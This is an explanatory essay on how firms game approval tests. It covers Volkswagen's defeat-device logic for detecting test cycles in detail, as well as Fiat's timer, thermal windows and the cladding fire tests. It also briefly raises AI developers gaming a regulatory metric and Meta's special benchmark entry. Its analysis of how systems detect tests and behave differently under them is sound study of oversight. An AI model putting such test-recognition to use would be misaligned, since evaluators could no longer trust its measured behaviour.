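# How regulated firms game compliance tests, and whether AI developers would do the same

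## What an approval test measures and what it leaves out

An approval test is a test whose result decides whether a firm may sell a product or do something else it wants to do. A new car model has to pass one before it reaches European dealers. Cladding for tall buildings has to go through fire tests, and for large banks the test is a calculation of how they would fare in a recession. Firms have sometimes passed such tests with products or balance sheets that did worse outside the test. The best-known case is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars switched off some of their emission controls when the software inferred that no test was under way. This is called gaming, which means raising a test result in ways that do not improve what the regulator wants to measure, or improve it much less.

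### Why regulators standardise the test

Regulators have to decide whether to approve a car years before they could measure how much every example pollutes over its lifetime, so they test a few examples in advance, under fixed conditions. *How They Did It*, an analysis by Contag, Li and colleagues of the software that two carmakers used to evade emissions tests, describes the American test. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds it in place while its wheels turn, and follows a prescribed sequence of speeds for 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes). It covers 17.77 km at an average of 34 km/h, with frequent stops and both a cold and a hot start. The protocol also fixes the temperature of the laboratory.

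Because the test conditions are fixed, a second laboratory can repeat the measurement and should get the same result, and buyers and regulators can compare models from rival firms. A half-hour indoor test also costs much less than months of testing on the road. Regulators publish the procedure, which, as Contag and colleagues note, lets an independent party run the test openly and fairly. Manufacturers can also learn from it exactly what conditions their products have to meet.

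Fixing the test conditions limits how much of real driving the test can cover. The American cycle is less than 0.01% of the distance driven by a car that lasts 200,000 km, and it includes no mountain pass or roof box. According to the European Environment Agency, the European Union's current laboratory test, the WLTP (Worldwide harmonised Light-duty vehicles Test Procedure), aims both to represent real driving and to produce results that are comparable between vehicles. These aims conflict because comparable results require constant conditions, while the conditions of real driving mostly change.

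Every approval test produces a result that stands in for the property the regulator cares about. For cars, the property is what millions of them emit over many years, and the result is the grams per kilometre emitted on one test cycle. For cladding, the property is whether a fire would spread up a finished building, and the result is what happened to one specimen. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this use of a part to stand for the whole synecdoche. They add that it would be risky even if nobody gamed anything.

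### Who runs the test and who pays

European cars need type approval. The European Union's vehicle regulation (2024) defines this as the procedure by which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, or a system or part of one, satisfies the relevant rules. The authority approves a design based on a few examples. According to the European Commission's *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars* (2018), the manufacturer provides about a dozen or more pre-production cars, which must be equal to the final product. If they meet the requirements, the national authority issues a certificate, and every car the manufacturer then builds carries a document stating that it matches the approved type. A type that fails may not go on the market.

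Most of the testing is done by organisations called technical services, which as of 2018 were paid directly by the carmakers. The Commission had proposed ending this arrangement because it could compromise the testers' independence, but the European Parliament and the member states did not agree. They did accept more checks after approval. Since September 2020 each country has had to test at least one car for every 40,000 new registrations, or about 435 cars a year across the Union at 2017 sales. Before that, the Commission said, such checks were "virtually non-existent". For years, then, the authorities relied on tests of pre-production cars, under conditions the maker knew in advance and at a laboratory the maker paid, and hardly ever checked cars after approval.

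Bank supervisors run stress tests on paper. The supervisor describes a hypothetical recession, with falling house prices and rising unemployment, and the test calculates how much capital (roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses) a bank would have left at the end of it. The US Federal Reserve runs its own models on data that the banks supply. In the European Union, the banks do the calculation themselves by a common method, and supervisors check and challenge it. Large banks help to fund their supervisors through fees, but they cannot switch to a different supervisor. The test's weak point is that the calculation starts from the bank's balance sheet on a date the bank knows.

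### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The usual shorthand for what goes wrong is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. The law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks, including Britain's, began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked incomes and prices most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the central banks had chosen. That year the economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The remark is now usually traced to the reprint in Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. The most quoted version, "When a measure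 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

It is easy to make too much of Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's law* (2018) includes a first-person account of the law's origin, which describes it as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the name for several distinct failures, which begin when people optimize for a useful metric so heavily that further optimization is ineffective or harmful. Optimizing for the metric may therefore improve things before that point.

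Before anyone's sales depend on a driving cycle, an engine that is clean on the cycle is probably clean on the road, because the same engineering produces both results. Once sales do depend on it, engineers have a reason to look for changes that affect only the cycle. A pass mark also creates what Bevan and Hood call "threshold effects" in target systems, where those below the line have a reason to improve, while those comfortably above it can let their performance slide down to the standard.

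Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar view from evaluating public programmes. In a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), he proposed that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law adds the second of these claims. One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Police can improve it by not recording complaints, which spoils only the number. They can also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he may not have committed, which damages justice as well.

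Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one anecdote closely resembles a product test. In Texarkana, contractors taught disadvantaged pupils and earned money according to the gains in the pupils' test scores. An outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. The contractors argued that their contract defined the goal as higher scores on that test, and that they had delivered them. Campbell also mentioned numbers that seemed to hold up fairly well, such as the US census and the cost-of-living index, so some measures withstand the pressure his law describes better than others.

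### Putting a number on the difference

Researchers on car emissions express the distance between the official result and reality as a percentage of the official result:

gap = (real value − official value) ÷ official value

The gap between a car's official and real-world CO2 emissions is expressed as a percentage of the official figure, so a car rated at 100 g/km that emits 119 g/km on the road has a gap of 19%. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, used readings from fuel meters on board nearly 8 million cars and found an average gap of 19% for European combustion-engine cars first registered in 2023, including hybrids that do not plug in. Plug-in hybrids of the same year had a gap of 401%, meaning they emitted about five times the official figure.

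Small differences between published gaps can come from how the cars were sampled and weighted. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gave petrol cars registered in 2021 a real-world average of 179.8 g/km against an official 145.3, a gap of 23.7%. Weighting the cars by distance driven reduced it to 20.4%. Díaz and colleagues found a gap of about 18% for petrol cars of the same registration year. Their sample was far larger and weighted to match new registrations, whereas the Commission's early sample came mostly from a few manufacturers and leaned towards heavier cars. In its looser sense, "gap" means any shortfall of real performance against a test result, even one that can't be expressed as a percentage, such as when a cladding panel passes its test and then burns on a building.

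### Four ways to game a test

| Kind of gaming | What the firm manipulates | Usually legal? | How outsiders can discover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the test, with a defeat device | The product's behaviour, which changes when it detects test conditions | No, apart from narrow exceptions | Measure the product in ordinary use; read its software |
| Special specimen | The sample or set-up that goes to the laboratory | No, if the firm passes it off as the product on sale | Buy the product on the open market and test that |
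| Test-cycle optimisation | The design or settings, tuned to the exact published conditions | Often | Compare test results with data from use, across many products and years |
| Window dressing | The firm's position on the measurement date | Often | Measure on other dates, or average over the whole period |

The legal column simplifies the law. European rules define a defeat device as any element of design that senses temperature, speed or some other parameter to make the emission controls less effective in normal driving. But they exempt devices that protect the engine from damage, and *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars* records that some member states accepted this justification from a number of manufacturers. An emission control that works fully only at laboratory temperatures could therefore be a crime, a permitted safeguard or aggressive tuning, depending on what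 the manufacturer can demonstrate about the engine.

Cheating is hardest to discover when the evidence is inside the product. A defeat device is designed to produce a good result during the test, so repeating the test will not expose it. Window dressing is at the other extreme, since a bank's own records may reveal it to anyone with the authority to ask for figures from a different week.

### What looks like gaming and isn't

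A gap between official and real-world emissions does not prove that a manufacturer cheated, and plug-in hybrids are the best example. Their official CO2 figure depends on a "utility factor", the share of distance they are assumed to cover in electric mode. Drivers charge these cars much less than the factor assumes. In the Commission's data for 2021, the official average was 39.6 g/km and the real-world average was 139.4 g/km, a gap of 252%. A major reason was the mismatch between assumed and actual charging and driving, which can produce such a gap without any manipulation of the laboratory test. A manufacturer might still choose a battery size because it lowers the official figure, knowing that many customers will never plug the car in, and that would be closer to gaming.

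For ordinary cars, the European Commission expected a gap between real and official emissions from the start. Under the previous European test, real emissions had risen to around 40% above the official values by 2017. The Commission assumed that the new test would give figures 21% higher than the old one. It therefore expected a gap of about 16% to remain (1.40 / 1.21 ≈ 1.16), because a laboratory cannot reproduce everything that happens on a road. Most of today's 19% gap was therefore anticipated, and it would be wrong to attribute all of it to misconduct.

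A change in the gap over time is more suspicious. If a test is merely unrepresentative, and the cars and the driving stay much the same, its error should be similar every year. Under the old procedure, according to Díaz and colleagues, the gap grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016, which an unrepresentative test would not cause on its own. Growth is only a clue, though, because the plug-in hybrids' gap also rose, from 265% to 401% in two years, and the overestimate of electric driving is still the main explanation for its size.

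Some responses to a test are real improvements, so it is a mistake to treat them all as gaming. A manufacturer that fits a better catalyst purely to pass has still made the car cleaner. A single figure often combines real and apparent improvement. Official average CO2 emissions of new European cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. Battery electric cars account for nearly all of the real fall. Among the remaining cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the estimated real figure by 1%.

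A regulator who sees only test results cannot distinguish between four situations that Bevan and Hood describe, because in each one the reported figures meet the target. Everything may be fine. Performance may have got worse where nobody measures it. People may have met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose, as when English doctors' practices had to see patients within 48 hours and many responded by refusing to book appointments further ahead. Or somebody may have manipulated the data. Telling these situations apart takes information from outside the test. For European cars, that information became available on a large scale only after 2021, when new cars had to carry fuel meters.

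Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a government restricts what AI developers may release and promises to ease the restrictions once a measure of society's defences, such as the share of known software flaws with a fix in place, reaches a set level. Everyone who wants the restrictions eased then has a reason to want the measure met, including developers with products waiting and advocates of open weights (releasing a trained model's parameters so that anyone can run and modify the model). The government may too, since authorities often want to show that they hit their targets. *Goodhart's law* observes that they can go easy on manipulation that lets them claim a success. Having a reason to game a measure doesn't mean that someone will, but there are records of how often firms have done so in the car, building and banking industries.

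## Defeat devices: products that recognise the test

Diesel cars are the best-documented products that recognise their approval test, because researchers and courts have examined the software.

### The legal definition

American law builds its definition in two steps. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* section begins with the "auxiliary emission control device". This is any element of a car's design, software included, that senses temperature, speed, gear or anything else in order to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls. A modern engine computer makes such adjustments all the time, and most of them are legal. A device of this kind becomes a defeat device when it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet in normal use, unless one of four exceptions applies:

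- The official test cycles already include substantially the same conditions.
- The car needs the device for protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The device works only in emergency vehicles, so that trouble in the emission controls does not cost an ambulance or fire engine its power on a call.

The exception for test conditions makes sense because the test itself would detect the extra pollution. Most disputes concern engine protection. The definition does not mention an intention to deceive. The only purpose it mentions is adjusting the emission controls, which an honest engineer may also intend.

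European law has effectively identical exceptions, according to a briefing by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation (ICCT, 2016). The procedure for claiming them differs. A carmaker applying for American approval has to list every auxiliary device in the car and explain what each one senses and why the car needs it. To hide a defeat device, such a carmaker has to leave it off the list or misdescribe it, and the omission alone can bring a penalty.

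### How the Volkswagen software worked

Contag and colleagues worked out how Volkswagen's defeat device operated from firmware, the software stored in the engine's control computer, and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. Bosch, a German parts supplier, made the computer and wrote its code. Carmakers chose values for the code's many constants to suit each model. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch created the defeat device and that Volkswagen enabled it. They could not be absolutely certain that the documents were genuine, but the key functions they described matched the firmware.

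They divide a defeat device into two parts, "monitor" and "modify". The monitor determines whether current conditions rule out an emissions test. If they do, the modify part changes how the engine runs. Volkswagen's monitor had an innocuous name in the documents, the "acoustic condition", and its output was a single variable that was 1 during a possible test and 0 in ordinary driving. It worked in four steps:

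1. As the engine started, the software checked that the coolant, fuel and oil were each between −50 and 140 °C, and that the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at 2,000 metres above sea level. If so, it set the variable to 1. Almost any start met these conditions, in a laboratory or on a driveway.
2. Once the car had exceeded a set speed, the software kept track of the time since that moment and the distance the car had covered.
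3. For each test profile in its memory, the software held a pair of curves. They gave the shortest and longest distances that a car following that profile could have covered by any given time. If the actual distance ever fell outside the pair, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the trip.
4. When it had ruled out every profile, it set the variable to 0, and the engine went over to its road settings.

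In symbols, let d(s) be the distance covered by time s, and let Lᵢ(s) and Uᵢ(s) be the lower and upper curves for profile i. As far as the curves were concerned, the car kept its test settings at time t as long as at least one profile i satisfied

Lᵢ(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ Uᵢ(s) for every moment s up to t.

A driver who spends the first ten minutes on a motorway at 110 km/h covers about 18 km, further than the whole half-hour American test cycle, so the software can rule that cycle out. Two cruder checks could also switch off the test settings: a timer that started when the driver first pressed the accelerator past a certain point, and a count of engine revolutions.

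The monitor became more elaborate over the years. The documents from 2005 and 2006 contain no distance curves. Five pairs of curves appear in May 2007, and the function sheet that Contag and colleagues analysed in most detail, a Bosch description of one software release from 2009, has seven. A later version for the VW Passat has ten. One of its profiles is so loose that it fits ten different official test cycles, and presumably a good deal of ordinary driving too. That version also rules out the loosest profiles if the driver turns the steering wheel more than 20 degrees from centre for over a second, because a car on a dynamometer doesn't need to be steered.

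### What Volkswagen gained

Each way of reducing nitrogen oxides, the pollutants at issue, in a diesel engine has a drawback. Exhaust gas recirculation mixes some of the exhaust back into the engine's intake air. The mixture has less oxygen and burns at a lower temperature, so less nitrogen oxide forms. But more soot forms, which clogs the filter that catches it. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles at normal load, while the standard required 120,000.

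Many of the cars also had a catalyst that stores nitrogen oxides. It fills up in 30 to 300 seconds, and the engine must then run on a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to clear it, which uses more fuel and makes more soot. Larger engines usually spray urea into the exhaust instead. This works better, but the urea tank needs regular refilling. Several Volkswagen models reportedly limited the urea outside the test.

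A car with a defeat device had these drawbacks during the test but avoided much of their effect on the road. The engine computer held two sets of constants and used one or the other depending on the acoustic variable. In 2005 the variable affected only one or two of the engine's subsystems, mainly fuel injection. By 2009 it affected nine or ten, including the one that controls exhaust recirculation. James Liang, an engineer in Volkswagen's diesel department, admitted in his guilty plea that he and his colleagues decided to cheat on the test after realising, in about 2006, that their new engine could not satisfy both customers and the stricter American standards.

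The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves new cars, reports in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that some of the cars emitted nitrogen oxides on the road at up to 40 times the legal limit. The larger three-litre engines emitted nine times the limit, according to a timeline by the Congressional Research Service.

### Why the detector need not be accurate

If a monitor mistakes ordinary driving for a test, the car runs clean for a while, with a small loss of fuel economy and filter life. Missing a real test is much worse for the manufacturer, because the car then fails in front of the regulator, so a manufacturer will accept many false alarms to avoid it. Contag and colleagues write that the monitor does not have to be perfect as long as its error is "one-sided". The devices they examined start in test mode and leave it only when something rules a test out.

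A manufacturer can build a defeat device by finding one common feature of real driving that never occurs in the test, which is easier than recognising the test with confidence. When General Motors built its 1991 to 1995 Cadillacs, testers kept the air conditioning off, so a car with it running was not being tested. General Motors designed the cars to give the engine a richer mixture of fuel and air whenever the air conditioning was on, which dealt with a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. The device would still have served its purpose if some owners never used the air conditioning and their cars stayed within the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

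The Fiat 500X, a small diesel SUV, used little more than a timer to change how it controlled emissions. Its software had two sets of rules for clearing the nitrogen oxide catalyst, which the documents call "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The homologation rules could trigger a clearing only during the first 1,600 seconds (26 minutes 40 seconds) after the engine started, and only until the car had burned 1.3 litres of fuel. After that, the real-driving rules took over and the car cleared its catalyst less often. Contag and colleagues point out that the cut-off coincides with the length of standard test cycles.

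Fiat Chrysler said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, or to run the emission controls only during one. A week later a German environmental group accused the 500X of exceeding the limits, and when Contag and colleagues published their analysis in 2017 the company had still not acknowledged a defeat device. Its statement may have been literally true, because a clock doesn't, strictly speaking, detect a test, and the cleaner rules also applied to the first 27 minutes of every ordinary trip. A legal definition based on the device's effect would probably cover a device like this, but one based on detecting the test might not.

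### How common the code was

Once they knew what Volkswagen's monitor looked like, Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for it. It looked for code that used one time value to look up two different curves and compared both results with the distance travelled. It then checked whether the curves enclosed an official test cycle. They ran the program on 963 Volkswagen Group firmware images (copies of the complete software for one version of an engine computer), and it finished 924, though the paper's introduction gives the number as 926.

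The program found a potential defeat device in 406 images, or 44%. In 333 of these, at least one profile was active. In the others, the manufacturer had filled the curves with values that no trip could match. The researchers also confirmed that the acoustic condition changed the exhaust recirculation settings in 247 images. The average search took less than two minutes.

These figures count software versions, and the sample came from tuning enthusiasts and Volkswagen's own website for repair shops, so they don't show that 44% of the group's diesels cheated. Some of the images with matching curves date from 2016, after the scandal broke, and the presence of curves does not establish what those cars did with them. The program looked for one particular design, so it would have missed Fiat's timer. It was also based on a device that other people had already exposed, so it could hardly have discovered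 the scandal.

### Discovery, denial and punishment

The discovery of Volkswagen's defeat device began with researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, who measured what diesel cars emitted in use and never looked at the code. They did not need to know how the device worked, or even suspect that there was one, because they took their measurements in conditions that the software was not written to recognise as a test. The EPA already had the power to test any car in normal driving conditions when it suspected a defeat device, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013). According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the excess emissions appeared both in older Volkswagens with a storage catalyst and in newer ones with urea.

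By then Volkswagen had been selling the cars in the United States since the 2009 model year. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reports that the company learned of the university's results in March 2014. The Passat software with the steering-wheel check is dated December 2014, nine months later, when California's regulator was already investigating. When regulators confronted Volkswagen employees about the software in the summer of 2015, the company denied using a defeat device. It admitted using one in September, eighteen months after learning of the results, and the EPA issued its notice of violation on September 18. The agency also refused to certify the company's 2016 diesels, which stopped their sale.

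Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and a civil settlement of $1.5 billion over about 590,000 American cars, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The total comes to about $7,300 a car. Worldwide, 11 million vehicles had the software, and the company has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to a 2026 Norwegian news report, Digi.no's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

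When American prosecutors announced the plea deal, they also indicted six executives and employees. In its documents, the government accused supervisors of lying to regulators or destroying computer files. Liang received 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental and engineering office in America, received seven years.

Volkswagen's case was legally easy, since the company had no exception to rely on and had lied about the device. But in the market where the cheating proved most expensive for the company, it lasted for several model years and ended because outsiders took a measurement that the approval process did not require. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," Kirill Levchenko, who co-wrote the firmware study, told UC San Diego. European regulators have since made road tests compulsory.

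### Emission controls that weaken in the cold

Other carmakers' diesels also often exceeded emission limits on the road. After Volkswagen's admission, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The other carmakers did not hide what their cars were doing, but claimed that the exceptions covered it.

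Many of the disputes concern "thermal windows". A car with a thermal window recirculates its exhaust fully within a certain temperature range and less, or not at all, outside it. Engineers have a real reason to design cars this way, because cooled exhaust gas can leave deposits and condensation in the system. But test laboratories are warm, so an engineer who wanted only to pass the test might choose much the same window. The sensor readings and emissions could be identical whichever reason the engineer had.

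In *GSMB Invest* (July 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Volkswagen whose exhaust recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. The court held that software imposing such limits is in principle a defeat device. It added that a manufacturer cannot invoke engine protection for a device that would have to operate for most of the year. Large parts of Europe are colder than 15 °C for much of the year, so manufacturers have little scope to justify similarly narrow limits.

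The English High Court has reached the opposite conclusion. Around 1.6 million owners sued many carmakers, and the court tried the central legal questions on 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Of the roughly 40 different devices the owners alleged, they claimed that only about seven recognised the test cycle, as Volkswagen's had. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, the judge, Cockerill (2026), said that on the owners' reading, a device would be illegal if it reduced exhaust recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment or two at −10 °C, and nearly every diesel of that generation would contain one. The judge also said that some of the manufacturers' arguments came close to giving them "carte blanche – so long as the test is passed."

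The European text defines a defeat device in almost the same words as the American one, including "for the purpose of". Cockerill treated purpose as central. According to the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the official summary of her judgment, a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and operate with the purpose of making the emission controls work better during the test than outside it. Proof that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. Both sides had agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's emission limits outside the test.

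On this reading, the owners lost on nearly every device they alleged. Lawyers at Brick Court Chambers (2026) count one prohibited device out of ten alleged against Mercedes, one out of six against Peugeot-Citroën, and none against the other three manufacturers. Cockerill found the Mercedes device, which adjusted the target temperature of the coolant, unlawful because of its purpose. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reported that she also found it did not make the emission controls less effective. By contrast, a thermal window that did increase emissions would be lawful if its designers had not aimed it at the test.

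The judgment offers much less support for the engine-protection defence. Cockerill also ruled on that exception, in case a higher court prefers a wider definition, and held that it covers only an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific hazard while someone is driving. Gradual fouling of a valve would be unlikely to qualify. Under the wider definition, most of the allegations would still fail, some because the devices operated only outside normal driving conditions, but more would succeed, including at least one against each of the lead manufacturers. The carmakers' victory therefore depends mainly on what "purpose" means, which is awkward for a regulator because the company holds most of the evidence of a designer's purpose.

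Under a wider definition, the owners would still have had to prove that each device made the emission controls less effective, and the court thought none of the methods for isolating the effect of one setting was entirely satisfactory. American rules put more of the burden of proof on the manufacturer. When the EPA investigates a design for heavy vehicles, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer to show that the design contains no strategy that weakens the emission controls in normal use, unless an exception applies. The manufacturer seems the better party to ask, because it knows what its software does.

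The English dispute continues. In October 2026 Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026), and the owners' lawyers have said they will ask the Court of Appeal directly. One of those lawyers, Martyn Day, told Legal Futures that the ruling would make Great Britain the only significant place in Europe where manufacturers are free to sell cars with such devices (*Appeal in offing after Dieselgate ruling goes largely for car makers*). Cockerill did decide that buyers can sue for breaches of the emissions rules, and another judge refused to postpone the trial on compensation. Mercedes has told a London court that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

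In the United States, the duty to disclose gives the government a second way to bring a case. In December 2023, the American engine maker Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion, the largest civil penalty in the history of the Clean Air Act, without admitting wrongdoing. The government alleged that about 630,000 of its engines for Ram pickup trucks had defeat devices, and that another 330,000 had auxiliary devices that Cummins had not disclosed. It is much easier to prove that a company failed to disclose a device than to prove why an engineer chose a particular temperature.

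## Test specimens that differ from the product sold

A manufacturer that supplies its own test specimen can game a test by sending the laboratory something better than what it sells. Unlike Volkswagen, it doesn't need software to detect when a test is under way. The laboratory may measure the specimen correctly, but the result doesn't apply to the product customers buy. Two makers of building insulation in Britain gamed fire tests this way, and the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu did the same with crash tests.

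### What the cladding fire test was meant to show

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) reconstructs, from emails and testimony, how manufacturers had tested the materials on the building. The flames spread so fast mainly because the aluminium panels on the outside had a plastic core, but the Inquiry found that the foam insulation behind them contributed too. Most of that foam was RS5000, made by Celotex. Kingspan, another manufacturer, says that its product K15 made up about 5% of the insulation the contractors bought, and that they used it without Kingspan's knowledge.

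Official guidance in England offered builders two main ways to insulate the outside walls of a building taller than 18 metres. They could use insulation of "limited combustibility", which ruled out both foams, or build a wall whose complete design had met the criteria in a large-scale fire test, BS 8414. According to the trade magazine Inside Housing, technicians light a fire under a nine-metre façade and measure how it spreads over 40 minutes. The wall fails if flames rise above the top of the rig, or if heat sensors pass 600 °C within the first 15 minutes.

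The test covers a whole wall, including the outer panels, the frame, the insulation and the barriers meant to stop fire climbing the cavity behind the panels. A pass applies only to walls built from the same parts in the same way. This was a problem for an insulation maker that wanted to sell to every tower in the country, because towers have many kinds of wall. Kingspan knew the rule. In January 2008 Ivor Meredith, who ran its fire tests, told his managers that the test house, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), was "adamant that approval only applies to what is tested".

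### Kingspan's test of an earlier product

Kingspan had passed once, in May 2005, with K15 behind non-combustible cement boards that nobody would have put on a real building. In 2006 it changed K15 to use a different blowing agent (the substance that makes the foam rise) and a foil facing with small holes. The foil's manufacturer had warned Kingspan that the holes could let gases from the heated foam escape and burn. Kingspan kept the name K15, did not tell customers about the change, and continued to cite the 2005 result until October 2020.

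Kingspan soon learned that the new foam burned differently. In a test in December 2007, the fire broke through the top barrier after 17 minutes, and BRE stopped early because it feared the laboratory would catch fire. In his report, Meredith called the fire a "raging inferno". Walls with the new K15 failed three more times in 2008. In a small-scale comparison that spring, the new foam caught fire faster than the old and gave off twice the heat. Two of Meredith's superiors later defended their inaction by pointing out that BS 8414 tests a whole wall, so some other component might have caused the failures. Meanwhile, Kingspan was telling customers that the 2005 pass applied to K15.

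Kingspan also advertised K15 as "Class 0", a rating for how a product's surface reacts to fire. To support the claim, it tested only the foil facing, fixed to a board that does not burn. One Kingspan employee had called the practice "a bit of a cheat". Kingspan's witnesses argued that the official guidance allowed it because the guidance referred to the surface of a composite product. The Inquiry rejected that reading as over-literal.

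In 2014 Kingspan went further and made foam specially for the test. A wall had failed in January, and the engineers concluded that they had no K15 on sale that could pass. They prepared a trial version with another blowing agent and thicker foil. A wall with the trial foam failed in March, but another, faced with terracotta tiles, passed in July. Kingspan never sold that foam. There was evidence that Meredith had arranged for labels reading "trial" to come off the boards before they reached BRE, whose report gave the insulation its ordinary trade name. (Meta did something similar in 2025, when it entered a special variant of its Llama 4 AI model in a public ranking.)

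After the wall failed its test in March, Kingspan complained and mentioned lawyers, but BRE still refused to classify it as having passed. BRE did issue a test report, which its burn hall manager, Philip Clark, later accepted did not make the failure very clear. Inside Housing reported that Kingspan used this report to obtain 29 "desktop assessments", written opinions that extend test results to untested walls. BRE wrote three of them. No wall containing the K15 that Kingspan was selling received a classification until June 2015, almost nine years after the new foam went on the market.

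### Celotex's fire-resistant boards

Celotex could not understand how its rival, Kingspan, had made a combustible foam fit for tall buildings. It calculated that between August 2012 and January 2013 it had missed the chance to sell 70,000 square metres of insulation because it had nothing similar. It gave the problem to Jonathan Roper, a recent business graduate with no scientific training, who worked out that Kingspan was relying on a single unrepresentative test and its customers' ignorance. He told his manager that doing the right thing would require "a complete re-education of the market" and probably a lawsuit.

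In slides for a November 2013 meeting, Roper put Celotex's chance of passing at less than 50% with aluminium composite panels and an improved fire barrier, 80% with a panel that had a better fire rating, and 90% with a cement board like Kingspan's. Celotex chose the 80% option, partly because it wanted to test a wall that people might really build. In the February 2014 test, flames went over the top of the rig after 26 minutes.

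For a second attempt in May, Celotex made these changes:

- It used outer panels 12 mm thick instead of 8 mm, with narrower gaps between them.
- It added 6 mm boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the height of the sensors that decide the result, and again at the top of the rig.
- It covered those boards with the thinner 8 mm panels, so that the surface of the wall would look as continuous as possible.

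The wall passed, but Celotex had changed the panels and added the boards at the same time, so we can't tell from the result which change mattered. One employee remembered Clark, who ran the test for BRE, saying that the wall would have passed without the boards, though Clark denied the conversation. Either way, no builder would have used the boards. BRE's report left them out of its list of components but included a photograph that showed them. Celotex asked BRE to remove the photograph. When BRE left it in, Celotex decided not to ask again, in case BRE noticed the omission and corrected the list.

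The insulation in this test was an existing Celotex foam under a new name. The unusual part of the specimen was the wall around it. Celotex advertised RS5000 as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height", wording it took from Kingspan's literature, and warned in smaller print that the result applied only to the wall as tested. That warning would have given some protection if the description of the wall had been complete. Because the description was incomplete, a builder who followed it exactly would have put up an untested wall.

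### What the test house and the certifiers knew

Clark denied knowing about the magnesium oxide boards, but the Inquiry concluded that he did. He had signed for the thinner panels that covered them, which were ruby-coloured and left a red band across the rig. The rig stood at BRE for 17 days after the fire. His head camera recorded him talking about "changing two things at the same time". There was no evidence that he stood to gain personally. The Inquiry blamed a gradual change at BRE, which had grown too close to its clients and put its finances ahead of its independence. Two colleagues reviewed the report, and neither asked about the white layer in the photograph.

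Kingspan also needed certificates, because architects and building inspectors relied on them. The first came in October 2008 from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier. The BBA included a sentence, proposed by Kingspan, stating that "the product" met the fire criteria, although only a complete wall can meet them. The BBA also had no test evidence for the Class 0 rating. Kingspan had not told the BBA about the new formula or the four failed tests, although its contract required such disclosures. For buildings over 18 metres, the BBA advised readers to consult Kingspan, the certificate holder.

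The second certificate came from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), the membership body for councils' building inspectors. LABC gave the assessment to David Jones, an inspector in rural Herefordshire, because his office was near Kingspan's factory. Jones had no training in fire testing, and his county had no buildings over 18 metres. LABC told him he could take the BBA certificate at face value. He met Kingspan's staff, read their brochure and the BBA certificate, and wrote that K15 could count as a material of limited combustibility, which was false. Philip Heath, a Kingspan manager, then ordered an end to large-scale fire tests of K15 and said the company would rely on LABC's certificate "until we are challenged". Because the two certificates came from separate bodies, an architect in 2009 could have taken the second as confirmation of the first, but both depended on what Kingspan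 had chosen to tell those bodies.

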